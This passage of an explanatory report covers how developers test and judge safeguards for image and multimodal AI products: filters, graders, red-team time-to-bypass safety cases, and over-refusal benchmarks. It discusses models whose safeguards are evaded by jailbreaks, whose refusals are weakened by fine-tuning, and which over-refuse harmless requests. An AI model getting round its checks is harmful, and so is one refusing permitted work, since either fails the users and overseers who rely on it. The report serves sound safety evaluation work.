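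Google recommends using filters and system instructions together. The filters still work if a user gets the model to disregard its instructions, and the instructions can cover subjects that have no filter category, such as a company's policy on discussing politics.

Google also calls the harms that a Gemini filter would miss "extremely rare". That seems optimistic for multimodal products, since Gemini 2.5 Flash missed more than a quarter of the harmful combinations of text and image in *Omni-UBench*. A newer model with a policy written for one app might do better, but the customer would need to test it.

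### A small firm's photo assistant

Suppose a firm with six employees builds an app that answers questions about things people photograph at home. Customers ask what is wrong with a houseplant or what a warning label means. The photographs also show children, strangers, letters and medicine. The table lists the firm's main risks and what it can do about them.

| Risk | What it inherits | What it must add | What it should test |
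|---|---|---|---|
| An upload shows child abuse | A scan or fixed block at OpenAI or Google | A procedure for any report the law requires | The app's response to a simulated block, never real material |
| A user wants to identify a stranger | Any refusal the model learned; on Azure, also a check on the request | An instruction to describe people without naming them from their faces | Photographs of consenting staff, with and without name badges |
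| A photo and question are dangerous together | Trained refusals, which can miss the connection | A check that receives both, and instructions to warn about hazards | Pairs such as two cleaning products and "Can I use these together?" |
| The answer about a medicine is wrong | Very little, because content filters don't check facts | A limit on medical use and advice to ask a pharmacist | Blurred, partly hidden and foreign-language labels |
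| One person keeps misusing the app | Provider monitoring, which may not identify that person | User accounts, usage limits and its own records | Whether staff can find and suspend one account |
| The app blocks an innocent photograph | The provider's defaults | A clear message and a way to complain | Ordinary pictures of beaches, wounds and family baths |

The safeguards the firm inherits depend on its provider. On Azure, the filters are already on and include one for identifying people in photographs. On Gemini, the firm would need to turn on the adjustable filters and probably write its own rule about faces. With OpenAI, it could call the separate moderation service, which OpenAI says doesn't retain the data.

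The app's system prompt needs to give specific instructions for the photographs people are likely to send, such as "Describe clothing and expressions, but don't identify anyone from their face." A general instruction like "Be safe" gives the model little guidance.

Photographs of people's homes are sensitive, so the firm might reasonably ask for zero data retention. But it would then have to do more of the monitoring itself, which would require keeping some information. It could keep the time, account and type of each block, and save the photograph only when someone needs to investigate.

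The firm also needs to measure wrong blocks on its own customers' photographs. If it received 2,000 uploads a day, NVIDIA's guard would wrongly block 2 of them at the rate it flagged diagrams, and 116 at the rate it flagged scanned documents. The app's users will photograph many labels and letters, so a test on diagrams could be badly misleading.

If the firm later lets customers edit their photographs, it will need new tests, because the app could then produce a fake picture of a neighbour. When OpenAI's image API blocks a request, it can report the general category of harm and whether the block came from the input or the output. OpenAI advises most apps to show users a generic message and keep these details for developers, who can use them to work out which check is making mistakes.

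### ChatGPT's results may not apply

The firm might look for reassurance in the system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5. OpenAI tested Sunburst, one of the two models the card covers, with prompts written to provoke violations, and 1.09% of them ended with an unsafe picture that the safeguards would have let through. OpenAI says its findings apply to the model and safeguard configurations it tested. It doesn't give separate results for the API or for the "auto" and "low" settings.

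An API customer can send a prompt straight to the generator, Sunburst, or have a chat model call it as a tool. In the first case, no chat model can decline the request or ask what the user wants. In OpenAI's 2025 test of image generation in ChatGPT, removing the chat model's refusals raised the share of cases with unsafe output by about half. The increase may differ for the newer product, which has different safeguards, but an API customer still can't assume that ChatGPT's figure applies.

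The API isn't always more permissive than the chat product. In *API Issue*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reported that the image API refused prompts that ChatGPT accepted, even with filtering set to "low". Others described the same problem, though one regular API user had not seen it. The generator can produce a different picture each time, so these few anecdotes can't establish that the API's filter is stricter. ChatGPT may also have rewritten the prompts before generating the pictures.

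The firm therefore has to test the app it will release, with its own system prompt, filter settings and kinds of photograph. It also needs to repeat the tests when it changes models, since a new model may come with a different filter.

### What fine-tuning changes

Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. The photo firm might do this to make answers shorter or teach the model to recognise the firm's products. Fine-tuning gives the customer some influence over model-level behaviour, which the provider otherwise controls even when the customer uses an API.

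A customer's fine-tuning examples may unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. If every example shows the model answering a question about a photograph, it may learn to answer questions it used to decline. Extra training had a similar unintended effect on Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals to give coordinates. The refusal rates in a system card describe the model before the customer changed it, so they can't establish how the fine-tuned version behaves.

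Fine-tuning therefore makes filters outside the model more valuable. Google leaves Gemini's adjustable filters off on the grounds that the model is already safe, but that reason would be weaker for a version that a customer had retrained.

Fine-tuning also limits privacy options, because OpenAI doesn't offer zero data retention for fine-tuning jobs and keeps the associated data until the API customer deletes it. The photo firm would need permission to use its customers' pictures for training. It should also run the same safety tests before and after fine-tuning, including harmless requests, to find out whether the model has become too willing to answer or too quick to refuse.

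## Measuring each layer and the whole before release

Before release, a developer can measure the model, the checks around it, or the output that reaches the user. OpenAI's April 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports all three and gives the underlying counts, so readers can work out how the layers combine.

OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts designed to produce pictures that break its policies. It generated a picture even when a check would have stopped the request in the real product. An AI model called a *grader* then labeled whether each picture broke the policies. OpenAI worked out separately which violating pictures its prompt check and its image check would have caught. If it had stopped each test at the first block, it couldn't have known whether the other check would have caught the same picture.

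### Two rates that multiply

The end-to-end unsafe rate is the product of two shares:

*end-to-end unsafe rate = v × m*

Here *v* is the share of generated pictures that violate the policy, and *m* is the share of violating pictures that every check misses, which equals one minus the checks' combined recall.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
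| Violating pictures | 685 | 464 |
| Violating share, *v* | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Pictures that escaped every check | 27 | 58 |
| Missed share, *m* | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| End-to-end unsafe rate | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The same recall can therefore be good or bad depending on the model. Instant mode would have had an unsafe rate of about 2.8% with 87.5% recall, and thinking mode would have had a rate of about 0.26% with 96.1% recall. A developer that judges its filter team by recall alone could also punish the team when the model improves, since better training can leave the filters with harder cases.

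The difference between 0.87% and 0.84% is not meaningful. With 27 escapes in 3,112 pictures, the true rate on prompts like these could plausibly be from 0.6% to 1.3%. For thinking mode, the range is about 0.6% to 1.1%, but the real uncertainty is greater because OpenAI ran the same prompts again after the first run produced too few violations to measure recall well. Repeated attempts at one prompt tend to have similar results, so they add less information than new prompts would.

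OpenAI doesn't report false alarms in the card. In instant mode, the grader found no violation in 2,427 pictures, but the card doesn't include how many of those OpenAI's checks would have blocked. Recall and the unsafe rate don't measure false alarms, because a check that blocked every picture would have perfect recall and an unsafe rate of zero.

### Do the layers miss the same pictures?

Two checks that each miss 10% of violations would together miss only 1% if their mistakes were unrelated. If they always missed the same pictures, they would together miss 10%, and the second check would be useless. OpenAI's figures are detailed enough to test this:

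| Violating pictures | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both checks caught it | 469 | 173 |
| Only the image check caught it | 129 | 184 |
| Only the prompt check caught it | 60 | 49 |
| Neither caught it | 27 | 58 |

In instant mode, the prompt check missed 22.8% of violating pictures and the image check missed 12.7%. If these mistakes were independent, the expected number of escapes would be:

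*685 × 0.228 × 0.127 ≈ 20*

The actual number was 27, about a third more than predicted, which is near the limit of what chance could explain. In thinking mode, about 56 escapes would be expected if the checks failed independently, and there were 58. So the two checks seem to make mostly separate mistakes, perhaps because one judges the request and the other the picture.

The prompt check added only 8.8 percentage points to the image check's recall in instant mode, but without it, 87 pictures would have gotten through instead of 27, and the unsafe rate would have been 2.8% instead of 0.87%. Without the image check, the rate would have been 5.0%. Developers choosing a second check can compare the options by how many of the first check's misses each one catches.

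The model and the checks overlap much more strongly. With the thinking model, the prompt check's recall fell from 77.2% to 47.8%, and the image check's fell from 87.3% to 76.9%. If the model's training had removed violations at random, the checks would have caught the same share of what was left. The checks missed 58 of the thinking model's 464 violating pictures, but at instant mode's combined recall they would have missed about 18.

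Thinking mode produced violating pictures 70% less often than instant mode, but the share of all pictures that both violated policy and got past the checks was only about 4% lower. Most of the violations it prevented were ones the checks would have caught anyway. Recall fell more for the prompt check than for the image check, possibly because many of the remaining violations came from requests that sounded harmless.

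This isn't a controlled comparison, because thinking mode also adds reasoning and web search. OpenAI also ran the prompts repeatedly, so a few of them may account for many of the 58 escapes. Still, the filters may not work equally well after safety training, so a developer has to test the new model and the filters together to estimate the benefit of that training.

### The September results for Images 2.5

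OpenAI's September card tests two newer models, Sunburst and Flare, and compares them with Images 2.0 on the same prompts. It sorts the results into safe pictures, blocked requests or pictures, and unsafe pictures that the product would have shown:

| Prompts | Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All policies | Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| All policies | Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
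| All policies | Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| Sexual content | Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Sexual content | Flare | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% |
| Sexual content | Images 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |

Safety on sexual content depends almost entirely on the checks. Sunburst made a safe picture from only about a tenth of the sexual-content prompts, and the checks blocked almost all the rest. If every block stopped a real violation, the checks missed about 0.6% of the violations in this category.

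The results for violent and nonviolent wrongdoing are almost the reverse. Sunburst made a safe picture from 86.9% of those prompts, but 2.86% ended with an unsafe picture, the highest rate of the nine categories. On the same assumption, the checks missed about 22% of the violations. OpenAI could probably reduce that unsafe rate most by improving the checks, but this could hardly improve the result for sexual content.

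OpenAI compared the models with McNemar's test, which is suited to comparing two systems on the same prompts. The test uses only the prompts on which one system succeeded and the other failed, and checks whether one system succeeded on more of them than chance would explain. Sunburst and Flare both made safe pictures significantly more often than Images 2.0 overall. But neither differed significantly from Images 2.0 in how often it showed an unsafe picture, either overall or in any category.

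The card doesn't give the number of prompts, but the percentages suggest there were few failures. The overall figures fit 3,112 prompts, which would mean 34 unsafe pictures for Sunburst, 44 for Flare and 51 for Images 2.0. The figures for sexual content fit 193 prompts, in which case the apparent fourfold improvement from 2.07% to 0.52% would be a drop from four pictures to one.

If those counts are right, luck also played a large part in which prompts each model failed on. The difference between 51 failures and 34 would have been significant if the two models had failed on largely the same prompts. It was not significant, so they can have had no more than about nine failed prompts in common. Most of the failures must therefore have been on different prompts, and another run might well produce a different list.

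Making many comparisons also risks finding differences that aren't real. The card makes 60 (two models, three outcomes and ten rows of results), and OpenAI didn't adjust for this. If nothing had changed, about three would still have passed the usual significance threshold by chance. Twelve passed it, all of them for safe or blocked pictures.

### When zero failures means up to 7%

For extremism, Sunburst and Flare both have an unsafe rate of 0.00%, and Images 2.0 has a rate of 2.56%. The percentages in this category are consistent with 39 prompts, or a multiple of 39. If there were 39, the Images 2.0 rate would represent one unsafe picture.

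A system can easily pass 39 tests and still have a serious failure rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is *(1 − p)^n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

*(1 − p)^39 = 0.05, so p ≈ 7.4%*

A true failure rate of about 7% would therefore produce no failures in roughly one test run out of 20. Even with 78 prompts, the limit would be almost 4%. A developer can estimate this limit by dividing three by the number of prompts, provided none of them produced a failure. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 prompts without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

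Rates from different tests can't be compared, even when they come from one company and describe the same product. Images 2.0 has an unsafe rate of 0.87% in the April card, for instant mode, and 1.64% in the September card. OpenAI doesn't explain the change. The number of prompts seems to be the same, so OpenAI may have rewritten the prompts, changed the grader or safeguards, or tested a different mode. Someone who compared Sunburst's 1.09% with the April figure would conclude that the new model was worse, but Sunburst had the lower rate when OpenAI tested both models on the same prompts for the September card.

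### How much to trust an AI grader

All these figures depend on the grader, and when violations are rare, a few grading mistakes can distort them. If the grader wrongly labelled 0.5% of harmless pictures as violations, that would be about 12 pictures in instant mode. Nearly all of them would pass the checks, because they are harmless, and be counted as escapes. They would make up almost half of the 27 escapes that OpenAI reported.

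Mistakes in the other direction would hide failures. If the grader and the image check both missed an obscure hate symbol, the picture would pass the check and OpenAI would count it as safe. OpenAI uses reasoning models for both jobs, so they seem likely to miss some of the same things. The September card says automated labels may contain errors, but neither card reports how often the grader agrees with people.

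Researchers usually measure such agreement with Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that would happen by chance:

*κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)*

Here *a* is the share of cases on which two graders agree, and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two graders each call 90% of pictures harmless. If they assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would agree on 82% of pictures. If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is only 0.5.

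How closely AI graders agree with people varies greatly with the material they grade. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) tested a grader on generated pictures, the material closest to OpenAI's task, and *SARSteer* (2025) tested one on answers from models that accept audio. *MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used answers that multimodal models gave under attack. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (Noe, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) used questions that become harmful only when paired with a photograph.

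| Study | Items people also labelled | Kappa, AI and people | Kappa between people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* | 120 | 0.72 | Not given |
| *SARSteer* | 500 | 0.81 | Not given |
| *MUSE*, full compliance | 140 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Noe and colleagues, no model answer | 400 | 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.68 |
| Noe and colleagues, with a model answer | 400 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.68 |

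The comparison with people matters because human reviewers disagree too. In *MUSE*, people struggled to agree on whether an answer gave full or partial help, so a grader could hardly have done much better. In the Japanese study, people agreed with one another far more than the graders agreed with them.

The two graders in that study, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, found only about a third of the unsafe answers when they saw the photograph but had no reference answer. When they were also given a good answer written by people, Gemini found 48% and GPT-4o found 70%. But only 30% of the answers GPT-4o then flagged were unsafe, partly because it marked down safe but curt replies, such as a plain "no".

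Noe and colleagues also found signs of favouritism. On a five-point scale, GPT-4o rated answers from GPT-5 an average of 0.85 points higher than people did, a larger gap than for any other model it graded. Gemini rated every model too highly. The GPT-4o result is a good reason to use a second grader from another company, although it doesn't show that OpenAI's picture grader favours OpenAI's generators.

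Grading errors can make a product look less safe than it is. In *SARSteer*, the grader wrongly flagged 43 safe answers and missed 3 unsafe ones, so it overstated the number of unsafe answers by about a fifth. The choice of grader can have a larger effect. Before its main experiments, *MUSE* compared GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 as graders on the same 190 responses. GPT-4o labelled 12.1% of them as full compliance with a harmful request, while GPT-5.2 labelled 4.7% that way.

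A grader that works for one kind of harm may not work for another. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that graders were better at spotting explicit harm such as violence than bad advice in regulated fields such as finance. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese test, altering the questions made graders disagree more with the reference labels in 45 of 49 combinations of grader and category.

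An AI grader's reliability can also vary by language. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on text tests that government AI institutes ran in ten languages. The AI grader disagreed with people on more than 5% of answers in six of the languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. In the most common kind of disagreement, the tested model gave a warning followed by harmful information, and the grader accepted the answer because of the warning.

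### Asking the grader ten times

To reduce grading errors, OpenAI has its grader judge each picture ten times and uses the consensus, though it doesn't say how many judgements have to agree. This works well against random mistakes. If each judgement had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, six or more of the ten would be wrong only about 0.6% of the time.

Running a grader repeatedly doesn't correct a mistake it makes every time. A model that hasn't learned a hate symbol will still miss it on the tenth attempt. Even different graders can share such mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 text answers that models had given to harmful requests and compared four automated graders with those labels. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless answers, the graders did only slightly better than guessing. For some kinds of request, they agreed almost unanimously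 and were still consistently wrong.

Those graders were mostly small, older models, and the test was unusually hard because people labelled only answers that another grader had flagged as harmful. This left out many easy cases where graders and people would have agreed that an answer was safe. OpenAI's grader, a reasoning model set to think at length, may be much better. Its ten matching judgements show that it is consistent, but people still have to check whether it is right.

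Matching averages are also weak evidence that a grader is accurate. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a test of conversations that include images, compared its grader with people on 50 answers. In one setting, GPT-4.1 received an average safety score of 2.77 from the grader and 2.81 from people. The averages could match even if the grader and the people disagreed about many individual answers, and an unsafe rate depends on judging each answer correctly.

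For a product like Images 2.0, two people could review all the most important cases in an afternoon, because the test produced only 27 apparent escapes in instant mode and 58 in thinking mode. They would also need to check a random sample of the pictures the grader labeled harmless, to look for violations it missed.

### Refusing harmless requests

A product can score well on safety by giving useless answers. In the Japanese study, LLM-JP-4-VL gave unsafe answers to only 7.5% of the questions with photographs. But its answers were often a single word, and people rated 5% of them as both safe and reasonably useful. GPT-5 was unsafe in 3.2% of cases and useful in 85.7%.

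To measure over-refusal, testers need harmless requests that a cautious system might mistake for harmful ones. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,600 such prompts for image generators. One is a request for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy infrastructure in Minecraft, a video game. The researchers used a language model to turn alarming but harmless text questions into image prompts. They then removed any that seemed dangerous and kept those that a small open model often refused. They also wrote 1,785 harmful prompts, so they could measure how often generators fail to refuse harmful requests as well as how often they refuse harmless ones.

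The systems they tested are now old, but the results show why both measurements are necessary:

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts handled safely |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL·E 3 through the API | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |

In general, the safer systems also refused more harmless prompts. The rank correlation between safety and these refusals was 0.898 across systems and types of harm, where 1 would be a perfect match. But DALL·E 3 through the API was safer than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro and refused fewer harmless prompts than either, so a developer doesn't always have to accept more of these refusals to make a system safer.

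DALL·E 3 refused almost three times as many harmless prompts in ChatGPT as through the API. Cheng and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had set stricter filters for the general public. Some refusals made little sense in either product. Among prompts about illegal activities, the ChatGPT version refused more harmless ones than harmful ones, which suggests that it was reacting to particular words.

Counting only refusals can also make a change look like an improvement when it gives many users pictures they didn't ask for. The researchers rewrote harmless prompts to sound less alarming. For prompts about illegal activities, this cut DALL·E 3's refusal rate in ChatGPT from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning.

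*DUAL-Bench* asked 18 models to describe pictures of written instructions. Each harmful instruction had a harmless counterpart, so testers could see whether the harmful content caused a refusal. Llama 4 Scout refused 12.7% of the harmless pictures, while each of the other models refused fewer than 2%.

For the harmful pictures, the ideal answer would describe the picture and warn about the text without repeating dangerous details. GPT-4.1 declined 70.4% of these requests and almost never gave the ideal answer. GPT-5 declined 2.8%, but it gave the ideal answer only 2.2% of the time and otherwise described what was there. GPT-5-Nano gave the ideal answer most often, at 12.9%. Refusal rates alone would make GPT-4.1 look cautious and GPT-5 look helpful, although both rarely gave the ideal answer.

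A developer may not share that standard, so it would need to decide what its own policy requires before using the score as a target.

OpenAI's 2025 tests of image generation included harmless requests, but neither of its 2026 image cards includes such a test, so we can't tell whether Sunburst's lower unsafe rate came with more harmless requests being blocked. A useful test for an image product would include family beach photographs, medical pictures, war history, horror films and edits to a user's own face, along with similar requests that the policy forbids.

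### From test prompts to ordinary use

OpenAI warns in both cards that its test prompts don't represent ordinary traffic. The rate in ordinary use depends on how often people make such requests and on how often harmless requests go wrong:

*unsafe rate in use = q × a + (1 − q) × b*

Here *q* is the share of ordinary requests that resemble the test prompts, *a* is the unsafe rate on those requests, and *b* is the unsafe rate on the rest. The cards estimate only *a*.

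Suppose one request in a thousand resembles the test prompts, and *a* is 0.87%. Those requests would produce about 9 unsafe pictures per million requests overall. If one in a million harmless requests accidentally produced an unsafe picture, the total would be about 10 per million. If one in 100,000 did, the total would be about 19 per million, and more than half of the unsafe pictures would go to people who hadn't asked for one. At the unaudited figure of more than 3 billion images a week, the totals would be about 29,000 and 56,000 unsafe pictures a week.

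The overall rate also depends on how many prompts OpenAI wrote in each category. If real misuse were split evenly between sexual content and wrongdoing, Sunburst's results in those two categories would average 1.69%, well above its overall rate of 1.09%. The test prompts are fixed, so they don't reflect how people who want a forbidden picture change their requests after a refusal.

The over-refusal figures have the same limitation. Cheng and colleagues chose prompts that a model was likely to refuse, so their result doesn't mean that DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused half of all harmless requests. A developer can use such a test to compare two versions of its filters, but not to predict how many customers will complain.

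Before release, the best available estimate probably comes from real requests to the previous version of the product. With suitable privacy protections, the developer can run a random sample of these requests through the new model and checks, and have people review what gets through and what gets blocked. The sample will contain few serious violations, so the developer still needs the adversarial prompts to test how the product handles them.

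## Deciding whether the safeguards are good enough to release

Once a developer has estimated how often its product will fail, it still has to decide what failure rate is acceptable. An unsafe rate of 1% might be tolerable for gory cartoons, but few people would accept it for sexual images of their classmates. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) offers a procedure for using test results to make this decision.

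### AISI's five steps for an image editor

Suppose a company wants to release a photo-editing feature. Most people will use it to change a background or remove a stranger, but some will try to make the people in their photos appear naked. The table applies AISI's five steps to that misuse.

| Step | What the company might write |
|---|---|
| 1. State what the safeguards must do | They must prevent a user with an ordinary account, no special skills and an evening to spare from turning a photograph of a real person into a sexual image |
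| 2. List the safeguards | Trained refusals, a joint check of the photograph and request, and a check of the finished picture; account suspensions; regular updates to the checks |
| 3. Gather evidence | Red teaming of the whole product and of each check alone, a fixed set of test requests, and automated attacks, with outsiders running or reviewing some of the work |
| 4. Plan to test again | Repeat the tests every month, after each change of model and whenever a new jailbreak spreads |
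| 5. Decide | A written argument that the evidence and the plan together meet the requirement |

The first step turns a rule for users into a rule the company can test itself against. If a usage policy forbids people to make sexual images of others, for example, the company's rule would be that its safeguards must prevent such images. AISI also recommends specifying who the safeguards have to stop, since a check that stops a curious teenager may not stop someone who makes these images for money.

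AISI groups safeguards by purpose. *System safeguards* stop someone who already has access from getting harmful results, so they include trained refusals as well as filters. *Access safeguards* stop people from getting access, and *maintenance safeguards* keep the other two working as attackers adapt.

Some evidence is hard to gather. The company can test the rule on undressing with photographs from consenting adults, but it can't ask testers to make sexual images of children. It might instead use lawful pictures to test how well its output check estimates age and, separately, how well it detects nudity. It would then have to explain why good results on the two tests should carry over when the check has to do both at once.

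AISI recommends asking outsiders to criticize the final argument and publishing a version of it, with sensitive details removed if necessary. But the procedure doesn't include a pass mark. If testers made 2,000 attempts and got 4 sexual images, the failure rate would be 0.2%. If 10,000 people a week then tried once each, about 20 would succeed. The company should decide before it sees the results whether it could accept that number, or it will be tempted to choose a limit the product already meets.

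### From red teamers' hours to a yearly risk

To choose a sensible limit, a developer needs to know how test scores relate to real-world harm. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* calls this a key challenge. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes one solution. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

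In one example, an imaginary AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The novice has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt takes more than two weeks. The developer has to show that, with safeguards in place, the assistant doesn't raise the expected harm above a fixed threshold.

Red teams often report the share of attacks that succeed. Clymer and colleagues measure how long it takes to get past the safeguards, because someone who has to spend months on this may give up:

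1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm. The team building the safeguards doesn't see it.
2. Red teamers try to get the information, using any wording and taking the requests in any order. The developer scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give.
3. For each red teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent.
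4. The developer adds time for account bans. It lets red teamers keep their accounts during the main test but adds a penalty whenever it would have banned a real user. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban.
5. The developer combines the results into one curve and extends it to longer periods.

The method depends on red teamers trying hard. The developer pays them large sums for success and makes sure they own no shares in the company, since a shareholder could profit from a release.

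The developer then estimates the yearly risk:

*risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the average damage from a successful attempt, *p(t)* is the chance that an attempt lasting time *t* succeeds, and *f(t)* describes how common attempts of that length are. The developer calculates the risk with the protected assistant and with no assistant. The difference is the *uplift*, the risk that the product adds.

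Safeguards reduce the risk by making each chance of success cost more time. If a novice makes *Q* requests a day, *r* requests take *r/Q* days with an unprotected assistant. With a protected one, they take an extra *E(r)* days, the time needed to get past the safeguards:

*p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)*

Suppose 20 novices a year make an attempt. Each needs 100 answers to have a 10% chance of success, and anyone who stops sooner fails. With no assistant, there would be 0.04 successes a year, and the developer will accept up to 0.1 more.

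| Assistant | Days needed | Novices who last that long | Successes a year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unprotected | 20 | 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 0.96 |
| Protected | 60 | 1 in 20 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Protected, with more patient novices | 60 | 1 in 5 | 0.4 | 0.36 |

Given the same red-team results, the safeguards pass if one novice in 20 keeps trying for 60 days but fail if one in five does. Red teaming can't measure how long attackers will keep trying, so Clymer and colleagues would survey experts to estimate this.

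The developer keeps testing after release, because many more people will then be looking for weaknesses. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In a simulated worst case, a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless, but the risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices still needed time to finish their attempts. Responding within a month was therefore fast enough. But the one-month limit is arbitrary, and the three-month delay depends on the example values in the simulation.

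The calculation rests on six assumptions, some of which the researchers acknowledge are false. They argue that a developer can compensate by choosing values that overstate the risk. One assumption is that the number of attempts per year stays fixed, although a capable assistant might tempt more people to try. Another is that attempts are independent, although attackers can share a jailbreak. Perhaps the weakest is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, since it might also correct a mistake that a novice would never have noticed.

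Much of the evidence in the safety case is expert judgement, including the evidence that the assumptions are cautious enough. Assumptions can also be too cautious. A developer that keeps overstating the risk will raise false alarms and may hold back a safe product.

Even with a good estimate of the added risk, a developer still has to decide how much of it, if any, it is entitled to impose on everyone else. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers AI systems that raise by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates able to produce a pathogen as complex as influenza, and that also help them plan an attack. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year.

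The method is a poor fit for the photo editor. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make when a few requests can do serious harm. One edit can produce a sexual image of a classmate in seconds, and a fix a month later won't help that classmate. For this harm, the company would do better to set a weekly limit on the expected number of such images and plan to respond within hours.

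### How OpenAI judged its image products

OpenAI's published decisions are simpler than a full safety case. For GPT-4V, OpenAI set a target of a 100% refusal rate on screenshots of harmful requests. This was easy to check, but it didn't account for how long an attacker would need or how much harm a failure would do. OpenAI gave no target for the model's other refusal tests, including the one on illicit advice.

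For some chemical risks, OpenAI relied partly on the model's lack of ability. GPT-4V would give information about making isotonitazene, a synthetic opioid, but OpenAI thought the model's errors limited its usefulness for such tasks. OpenAI also applied its assessment of GPT-4's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to GPT-4V, because accepting images didn't meaningfully change what the model could do in those areas.

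After the bioweapons expert warned about a few pictures from ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI chose safeguards as if the model had high capability in biology. This was a reasonable precaution, because adding a check is probably easier than proving that no picture could be dangerous.

OpenAI's 772-image test of the monitor for this risk was large enough to be useful. If all the images violated the policy and the monitor caught 95%, the margin of error would be about 1.5 percentage points. But OpenAI didn't publish a minimum recall that the monitor had to reach. It also assembled the images itself, so the result doesn't measure how long a determined person would need to get a dangerous diagram past the monitor.

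For Images 2.5, OpenAI adapted biology and cybersecurity tests written for language models. It told the image model to draw a picture containing its reasoning and a final answer, then graded only the answer. Neither version of the model reached OpenAI's threshold for high capability in either field. Keeping the biology safeguards still seems wise, because a model that answers test questions badly might still turn a dangerous procedure supplied by a user into a clear diagram.

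### What company frameworks require

OpenAI's biology threshold comes from its *Preparedness Framework*, which it revised in April 2025. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could introduce unprecedented new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

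The framework tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Sexual images, political fakes and imitated voices fall outside these categories, although they are among the main risks of image and voice products. OpenAI tests its image products against its usage policies, but neither of its 2026 system cards for image products gives a rate of unsafe outputs that would have stopped the release.

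Reaching a threshold doesn't necessarily prevent a release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model with Critical capability in cybersecurity. This meant that, with the right tools and access, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by requiring stronger safeguards for the release.

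In August 2026, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described protections for research, internal use and public release, including safety cases and oversight by a board committee.

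Anthropic has also tied stricter safeguards to what a model can do. In February 2025, it warned that its next model might well need a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, and it activated them for a new model that May. It followed the same approach when it limited Claude Mythos 5 to approved partners.

Researchers at Google DeepMind, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), aim to justify releases with safety cases. A safety case can argue either that a model lacks a dangerous ability or that safeguards prevent its misuse. The paper uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which ties the argument to a given application in a given environment, so a safety case for a chat app wouldn't automatically cover the same model sold through an API. However, an aim in a research paper is weaker than a company rule that could stop a launch.

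In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored what 12 companies had promised in their safety frameworks, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%.

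| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---:|---:|
| Governance, such as audits and clear responsibility | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and other ways to reduce risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 28% |

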